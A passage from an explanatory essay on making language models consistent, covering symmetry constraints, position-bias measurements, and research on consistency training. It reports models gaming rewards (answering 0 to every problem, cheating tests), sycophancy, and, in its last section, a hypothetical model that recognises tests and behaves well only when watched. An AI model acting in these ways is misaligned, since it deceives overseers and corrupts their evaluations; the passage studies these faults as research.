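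They prove that this cannot make the model fit the true distribution of text worse. Let Z be the probability that a text the model writes freely is canonical throughout. Exact conditioning divides the probability of every canonical text by Z, so none becomes less probable. The improvement in fit, measured in bits per text, is

−log₂ Z

If every text is already canonical, Z is 1 and nothing changes. If only half of them are, the improvement is one bit.

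Ordinary masking distorts the odds here too, but Vieira and colleagues prove that it cannot worsen the fit either. As in the proof from Nguyen and colleagues, this is because removing tokens that never lead to a correct text can only raise the probability of correct texts.

The improvements were small. On Wikipedia articles, masking reduced the error of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 248.2 to 245.8 bits per text, and exact conditioning reduced it to 246.8. On these articles, masking did better than exact conditioning for five of the six models, so distorting a model's probabilities can sometimes move them closer to real text. On a second collection of texts, exact conditioning did better for all six.

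Vieira and colleagues also built the rule into the output layer of two GPT-2 models and fine-tuned them. They reasoned that a model doesn't have to learn a rule the layer enforces, so it can use its weights for something else. With suitable settings, these versions consistently fitted new text slightly better than versions fine-tuned without the rule.

These guarantees depend on the check never rejecting a correct text. Real tokenisers divide text at spaces and punctuation before forming tokens. The researchers' fast check left out this step, so it sometimes rejected canonical text. They had to add a list of exceptions because the model would otherwise have given some ordinary texts a probability of zero.

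## Whether larger models make built-in constraints unnecessary

Even a constraint that is easy to add is wasted effort if a larger model would learn the rule anyway. Many researchers expect this to happen, because general networks trained on more data have often outperformed networks with built-in knowledge of the task.

### The record of hand-built structure

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case that larger models make built-in constraints unnecessary in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, summarise the essay as arguing that models with built-in structure, such as symmetry, often fall behind in the long run because larger models can learn the structure themselves. Pres and colleagues rely on the same history, in which researchers once shaped a model's behaviour mainly through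 its design and developers now do it mainly through data.

In image recognition, a convolutional network looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so if a cat moves to the left, the network's internal response moves with it. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and have no such rule, but Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that they match or beat convolutional networks with enough data.

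Gruver and colleagues measured how well hundreds of trained image models respected symmetries such as shifts and rotations. Larger and more accurate models tended to respect them better, whatever their design. Vision transformers often respected shift symmetry better than convolutional networks did.

A learned symmetry can beat the convolutional networks' built-in one because the built-in one was never exact. These networks shrink the picture as they process it, for instance by keeping every second value. If a row of fine stripes reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, but if the stripes move by one pixel, it gives 0, 0, 0. The study therefore compares learned symmetry with an inexact built-in one, and it doesn't show that training can match an exact one.

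Defenders of built-in structure reply that training shapes a network's behaviour mainly around its training data. A model that has learned to ignore small shifts in holiday photos may still react to them in X-rays, whereas an exact rule built into the network's arithmetic applies to both. The measure that Gruver and colleagues used can't rule out such failures, because it averages over many images and covers only tiny shifts.

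### Falling objects

Physics offers cleaner tests, because the symmetries are exact. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, trained networks to predict how three to ten solid objects move as they fall and collide. The network receives the objects' positions at two moments and predicts them at a third. If someone rotates the whole scene, the right prediction rotates with it:

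f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

where g is any rotation, shift or reflection. This is the same property, equivariance, that makes Set-LLM indifferent to the order of options.

They compared an ordinary transformer with one that has this symmetry built in. They also trained the ordinary transformer with data augmentation, altering the training examples in ways that should not matter. They rotated, shifted or reflected each scene in a new way every time it was used in training.

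With few distinct examples, the symmetric network did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network was trained on each example thousands of times. This supports enforcing consistency by training, since a developer who can generate variations of the examples doesn't need a special design to make up for scarce data.

Augmentation made no difference when data were so plentiful that the network saw each example only once, and there the symmetric network kept an advantage. Brehmer and colleagues varied the amount of computation used in training, C, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and fitted a curve to the lowest error each design could reach:

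ordinary network: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

symmetric network: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

At 10¹⁸ operations, the symmetric network's error is about half the ordinary network's. By these formulas, the ordinary network would need about 12 times as much computation to match it.

The practical advantage may be smaller. One network could take up to ten times as long to train as another with the same number of operations, and the software for the symmetric network used the hardware less efficiently. Better software might fix that, but ordinary transformers have already had years of software optimization.

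The largest language models of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times more than the biggest experiment by Brehmer and colleagues, so it is also hard to say what would happen at that scale. If the formulas held exactly, the ratio between the two errors would shrink slowly, from 2.3 at 10¹⁶ operations to 1.8 at 10¹⁹, and the ordinary network would catch up at around 10²⁷. But the margins of error on the two exponents are wider than the difference between them, so the ratio might instead stay constant or grow. Brehmer and colleagues describe the advantage as roughly constant over the range they tested and decline to extrapolate.

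### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in constraints grows with scale. Their networks, trained on up to 34 million examples, predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. When the molecule rotates, the energy should stay the same and the forces should rotate with it.

One study compared four designs. The first had no built-in rotation symmetry. The second used distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates. The other two used geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule, simple ones in the third design and richer ones in the fourth. The exponent in the error formula improved as the built-in symmetry became richer.

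A better exponent matters more as models grow. Suppose the error of one design falls as 1/C^0.2 and that of another as 1/C^0.3, where C is the amount of computation. With 1,000 times as much computation, the first error falls to a quarter of its old value and the second to an eighth, so the ratio between them doubles. The advantage also grew when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh counted hours of GPU time instead of operations, which partly answers the objection about slow software.

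They also tried to get the same benefit without changing the network:

- They added a training penalty. The software rotates a molecule at random, and the penalty measures how far the network's prediction is from the correct answer rotated in the same way. This did not seem to help as much as building the symmetry in.
- They gave the trained network rotated copies of each molecule when using it, much as voting gives a language model every order of the options. This lowered the error by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged, and extra copies soon stopped helping.

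These results count against the idea that a soft constraint can always replace a hard one. But the four designs differ in more than their symmetry, so some of the difference in exponents may have other causes. For example, one design lets up to four atoms influence each message. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers that they made as similar as they could, so their smaller claim is easier to trust. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out ordinary transformers because those models trained unstably on this task, and they kept every model small enough for one GPU.

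Pres and colleagues also cite the study by Brehmer and colleagues as evidence that ordinary training can produce consistency if the data cover enough cases. The study supports both sides, since augmentation made up for scarce data and the built-in symmetry saved computation.

### Why rotation is easier than rewording

Brehmer and colleagues chose their task partly because its symmetries are "known and exact". A few numbers describe any rotation, and a program can apply it to any scene and calculate how the correct answer changes. But rotating an object without also rotating gravity changes how it falls, so the researchers included the direction of gravity in the input and rotated it too.

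Paraphrase has no such description, and a language model asked to produce rewordings will sometimes change the meaning.

There is a deeper difficulty as well. Two rotations in a row make another rotation, so a network can safely ignore any number of them. Small rewordings do not combine so safely. Consider this chain:

1. Most of the patients recovered.
2. The majority of the patients recovered.
3. The patients generally recovered.
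4. The patients recovered.

Many readers would accept each step as a fair paraphrase, but the last sentence could mean that everyone recovered. A network whose output could not change at any step would have to treat the first and last sentences as identical. So besides being hard to build, exact invariance to rewording is the wrong goal if the rule allows slightly loose paraphrases.

Reordering answer options is much more like rotation. A program can list every order, reshuffling a shuffled list gives another order, and the right answer stays the same unless an option refers to another by its position. The physics results therefore give some reason to expect that a design such as Set-LLM would still help in larger models. They provide very little evidence about rewording, where developers have to rely on ordinary training or on training that compares related answers. Egressy and Stühmer tested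 Set-LLM only on models with up to about 8 billion weights, so its advantage at larger sizes is unknown.

### Order effects in current language models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much answer order still affects models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion weights. They ran about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, then at B, C and D in the others. If position made no difference, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four runs would be zero.

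The table gives the gap in percentage points on the English questions. The last column also includes a fourth setting, in which the prompt had five examples with worked reasoning.

| Model | Weights | Answer only | Answer only, after five examples | Asked to think step by step | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
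| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | not public | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 in the fourth setting, 4.4 on average |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but their figures show little clear improvement beyond 8 billion weights, after a drop between 1.7 and 8 billion. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many weights as Qwen3-8B, but its average gap is only 0.8 points smaller. When the models had to answer immediately, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Size is also only a rough guide, because some of these models use just a fraction of their weights for each token.

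Reasoning before answering made a more consistent difference. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the gap for six of the eight, including a drop from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B. Li and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models in extended reasoning mode and describe models trained to reason this way as nearly immune to position bias. Reasoning takes more time and computation for every answer, whereas a symmetric network or a fixed order adds little of either once it is in place.

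The results for long inputs are similar. Li and colleagues gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document around. Averaged over four languages, accuracy varied with the position of this document by 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.1 for Qwen3-8B, 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Most models did best when it came first or last.

### Away from English

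The same study provides some evidence that learned regularities weaken on less familiar material. Li and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test in four other languages, asking the models to think step by step. These are some of the gaps:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
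| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Qwen3-32B had gaps of less than four points in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, but a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. A developer might have tested only the first four languages and missed the Arabic gap. The tests in other languages used only 1,425 questions each, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but these outliers are far too large for that.

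Unfamiliarity with a language can't fully explain the gaps, since GPT-5.2 had its largest gap in Chinese, which has a huge amount of text online. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. That is the best evidence here that better models learn the rule on their own, though one model's success doesn't establish a trend. A network that can't react to the order of the options would have a gap of zero in any language, even if its answers were poor.

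### Easy questions, many times over

Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests the newest models on 136 families of four related questions, an original and three variants. In one, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

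The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five all scored 100%, so they could answer correctly but did not do so reliably.

The models' mistakes were concentrated on certain inputs, as were the invalid graphs in Zhang's tests. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and gave 16 right answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have done so only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶).

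Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so these percentages don't describe easy questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters got 90.8% of the questions right on one attempt. No rater had to give 16 right answers in a row, so we can't tell from the exam whether people are more consistent than the best models.

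The exam also does not measure only invariance to rewording. Some variants change the objects or the layout, which may change the right answer, and a model that makes the same mistake 16 times fails the family even though it is perfectly repeatable. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 families include images and 57 use only text. Errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text, so the remedy that worked best against order effects may not work for images.

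### From averages to worst cases

The figures from Li and colleagues can also understate inconsistency. A model that scores 90% with the correct answer in each of the four positions has a gap of zero, whether it misses the same 10% of questions every time or a different 10% each time. In the second case, moving the answer changes the result on 40% of questions. The gap is therefore only a minimum for the share of questions affected. GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese means that at least 20.8% of questions went from right to wrong between two of the positions.

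Moving the correct answer through four positions also covers only four of the 24 possible orders. This test would have missed LLaVA's mistake about the cartoon clock, because the correct name stayed in second place while the other three moved.

Even if a model passed all 136 families of Humanity's First Exam, we could say with 95% confidence only that it would fail fewer than about 2.2% of similar families. To lower that limit to one in a million, the model would have to pass about three million families without a failure. The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. The Arabic results for Qwen3-32B show that this assumption is risky, and it is plainly false when someone is searching for inputs that make the model fail.

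How much a built-in constraint matters depends on the use. For a student checking homework in English, a large model that reasons before answering is probably already consistent enough about order. A company that uses a model to choose between job applicants has more reason to want a guarantee, because even a small average bias towards the first name on the list could decide who gets a particular job. The company can get a guarantee that the order of the list won't affect the model's choice, but not that the phrasing of applicants' letters won't.

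## Whether a more consistent model is a better one

Researchers who enforce consistency by design and those who enforce it by training both treat it as worth having, but a consistent model can still be wrong or behave badly. For example, a model whose choice doesn't depend on the order of job applicants may still choose the wrong one every time.

### Perfect scores for useless answers

Suppose a developer asks three systems for the release year of each of ten films, wording each question in two ways. None of the films came out in 1987.

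| System | Right answers | Pairs of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Always answers "1987" | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Always declines to answer | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Training for agreement alone would favour either of the useless systems over the ordinary model. Pres and colleagues recommend also rewarding helpful, specific answers, which can prevent this. If L is the share of right answers, their soft objective, L + λE[φ], gives the ordinary model 0.8 − 0.2λ and the useless systems 0, so the ordinary model scores higher when the penalty weight λ is below 4. Pres and colleagues also suggest limiting how far training can move the model from its original behaviour.

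The remedy is weaker when nobody knows the right answers, because L then can't separate a right answer from a confident wrong one. In that case, some researchers train models on agreement alone. The model answers a question several times and earns a reward when an answer matches the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that when this training went on too long, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on new problems collapsed. The model wrote random text followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues report a model that earned full reward by answering 0 to every problem.

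Less extreme cases follow the same logic. When Claude gave five dates for *Puratchikkaaran*, 1987 came up twice and three other answers once each. Suppose these shares are its real probabilities, and each answer's reward is the chance that another attempt agrees with it. Then 1987 earns 0.4, the other answers earn 0.2 each, and the average reward is

0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.28

The answer 1987 earns the highest reward, so training makes it more probable and the other answers less so. This raises the reward for 1987 further, and the process repeats. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is true.

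Developers can add a training term that keeps the model's probability spread over many answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if this term treats all answers alike, it leaves their ranking unchanged. Such a term could keep 2008 among the model's possible answers, which would help if someone later checked them, but 1987 would still rank first.

Agreement among a model's answers is useful evidence that they are correct when its mistakes vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model repeats. They drew 15 answers per question from Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

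One way to detect errors is to measure how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Tan and colleagues scored this method by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Training that makes varied errors self-consistent would therefore make them harder to detect with this method.

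A different model can help reveal errors that a model makes consistently. A Llama model with 70 billion weights consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model with 14 billion weights repeated an error.

### Four planted faults

Consistency can preserve bad behaviour as well as false answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and deliberately trained copies of them to have one of four faults:

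- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by writing code that works only on the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on a misleading shortcut. These models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.
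- **Sycophancy** here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

They then trained the faulty models further with one of seven methods and measured the fault again. Two of the methods were activation consistency training, which matches internal states, and bias-augmented consistency training, which matches answers. In the other five, the model produced its own training examples:

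- It wrote three answers and kept the one to which it gave the highest probability.
- It wrote three answers with different decoding methods, and a separate small model picked the best.
- It kept an answer only if it agreed with a version written step by step or in JSON.
- It wrote a draft and then improved it.
- It scored its own answer and trained on the answer and score together.

This is a broad use of the term "consistency training", since some of these methods never compare answers to related questions.

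Africa and Mani report 602 runs. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often models showed each fault. The last two columns cover models with up to 20 billion weights. Plain self-training is a control in which the model trained on one of its own answers to each prompt, with no scoring, choosing or revising.

| Fault | Activation consistency training | Bias-augmented consistency training | Range for the other five methods | Plain self-training |
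|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 | −27.7 to −1.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 | −5.3 to +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 | −1.7 to +7.8 | −0.7 |

Results varied a lot between runs. Activation consistency training failed to reduce sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Bias-augmented training failed to reduce it in 13 of 20, which could be due to chance. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking fell in 63% and emergent misalignment in 72%.

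The large falls in reward hacking may have come with serious damage to the models' general abilities, which could also have left them less able to cheat. After the two methods in the first columns, models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing scores 25%. After the other five methods, they averaged about 52%. However, another table in the paper gives an average of only 37% for those five, so the size of the damage is unclear.

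### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani explain the pattern by how stable each fault is. Reward hacking took many forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing at the tests. They call such a fault brittle because small changes in the prompt or the sampling disrupt it. Pressure to be consistent therefore tends to remove it. Sycophantic answers nearly all followed one template of praise and agreement, so this fault is stable and the same pressure reinforces it.

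Some evidence for this comes from comparing the training answers written by two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models, not one model under different wordings.

Plain self-training, the control, reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs, as many of the other methods did. Africa and Mani conclude that training on a model's own output is enough to weaken brittle faults, and that choosing or revising the answers helps to strengthen sycophancy. The second conclusion is less certain, because only one of the five methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did in direct comparisons. The control also always picked the most probable token, whereas most of the other methods sampled at random.

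A model's size can change which faults are stable. The five methods raised reward hacking in all ten runs on models with 70 billion weights, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking may be more coherent in larger models. If so, a developer can't assume that training which removes a fault from a small model will also remove it from a large one.

The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. The five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The average change was −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had already received that training. This is reassuring for developers who start from a finished chatbot, but some apply consistency training earlier.

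Irpan and colleagues had found that the same two methods, matching answers and matching internal states, reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani think this happened because those models usually answered well without a misleading cue, so training spread that good behaviour to prompts with cues. In the models with planted sycophancy, most of the behaviour that training could spread was bad.

This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the result. In the paper's example, the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no user opinion for a sycophantic model to agree with, so the model's answer should be a reasonable target.

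Africa and Mani advise developers to remove stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and to test for misbehaviour again afterwards.

### Can enforced rules entrench errors too?

Enforced rules can also preserve errors or introduce new ones. If a claim ledger records the wrong direction for a trial's result, every report based on it will repeat the error. BeliefBank's rules led the system to conclude that a rat is a cat.

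People who favour enforcement can reply that these errors are in written rules. Once someone notices that having a tail is poor evidence of being a cat, they can delete that rule, whereas fixing a fault in a model's weights takes retraining. Enforcement also doesn't change the weights, so an error doesn't reinforce itself the way the 1987 error did.

The reply works for rules that people can read, but someone has to notice the error first. Consistency makes errors harder to notice, because comparing two reports from the same ledger will never reveal a mistake that appears in both. A person has to check the rule against an outside source.

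The reply that people can correct faulty rules is much weaker when the rules are learned. ConCoRD uses a second model to judge whether one statement contradicts another, so nobody can correct a bad judgement by editing a written rule. REFLEX writes its rules as readable sentences, but it produces new ones for each question, so correcting one does little to improve the answer to the next question.

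Africa and Mani also tested a learned standard from outside the model. They used a separate network, trained to score answers, to pick the best of several, then trained the faulty model on those picks. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although it rose by just 1.5 points on average. Using the same network to filter finished answers would leave the model's weights unchanged, but it would favour the same kinds of answer. Strictly enforced rules are therefore easy to correct only if people can read them and they apply to many cases.

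### When an answer should change

A model should sometimes change its answers. If a user says that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, the model should change both the day it gives for the meeting and its answer to whether the user is free on Wednesday. Pres and colleagues count this as consistency because their formula can require related answers to change together. In principle, a consistent model can therefore still learn from new evidence.

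Consistency training often fails to teach models the difference between evidence and pressure. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four methods, including matching answers, matching internal states and rate matching. They then added hints, such as "I believe the answer is B", to questions that the models had answered wrongly. Each hint named either the right answer or a different wrong one.

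Before training, the models followed right hints and wrong hints each on more than half of the questions. Training made them follow both far less, and it reduced the influence of right hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the correct answers to choose the training targets, so that the model would learn to accept right hints, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of hint.

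It is reasonable for a model to ignore a bare opinion from a user who is guessing, but less so from an expert, and it is worse to ignore real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) follows a model's answer with either unsupported pressure or genuine evidence. Methods that made models resist the pressure often made them less likely to accept the evidence. The paper also finds that resisting pressure and accepting evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network, which may be why it is hard to change only one.

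*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that, among current models, those that gave in to users more often also made better use of new information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. A model may therefore score low on sycophancy only because it rarely changes its answers, even when new information warrants it.

Training on both correct and incorrect suggestions seems to help. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion lost the ability to accept correct arguments, while models trained on a balanced mix had the best overall accuracy. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which hints were right half the time and the model was rewarded for correct answers. Those models still did well when the hint was right. Both approaches need an answer key, which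 ordinary consistency training does not.

Answers should also differ when users want different things. Pres and colleagues discuss groups of users with different values. Two users from the same group should get answers that match in substance, but users from different groups should get different answers where their groups' principles conflict. A vegetarian and a hunter who ask what to cook for a holiday shouldn't get the same menu. If training didn't require this difference, it could push the model towards an average answer that suits neither. Pres and colleagues add that users should state these preferences themselves, so that the model doesn't guess them from traits such as race or sex.

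Other questions have several good answers. Suppose a model recommends Rome to half of the people who ask where to go in Italy, and Florence to the other half. Two of its answers, picked at random, would agree half the time. If it always recommended Rome, agreement would rise to 100%, but its advice would be no better. Rate matching would at least let the model keep recommending both cities.

Creative work often calls for variety, so a thousand people who ask for a bedtime story shouldn't all get the same one. Within one story, though, a character's brother shouldn't become her cousin. A developer therefore has to decide which parts of an output should match, and between which requests. A second model can be used to check whether two answers conflict, but the developer still has to judge whether the conflict matters.

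### Consistency and deception

Pres and colleagues also consider objections that would apply even if consistency training worked as intended. One is that if a network trained on human feedback judges consistency, the model may learn to exploit that network's mistakes or comply only superficially. The risk is greater when the model explains its own behaviour, because plausible-sounding explanations easily persuade people. Pres and colleagues respond that developers should use human feedback sparingly and not treat it as the final standard.

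A more speculative objection is that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, because storing one description of what it tends to do may be more efficient than storing thousands of separate habits. Such a model might recognise when developers are testing it. If its goals were bad, it could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

Pres and colleagues don't think this is a decisive argument against consistency training. They argue that a model trained to describe its behaviour accurately would be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive. Deception would also be harder to keep up if the training compared the model's words with its actions across many different situations. They still consider separate tests for deception essential.

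Their reply depends on the range of situations that the training covers. If it covers only situations that the model can recognise as tests, a model that behaves well only in tests would get a perfect score. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent fault, as sycophancy was. If they are right, consistency training could make an already deceptive model more deceptive.
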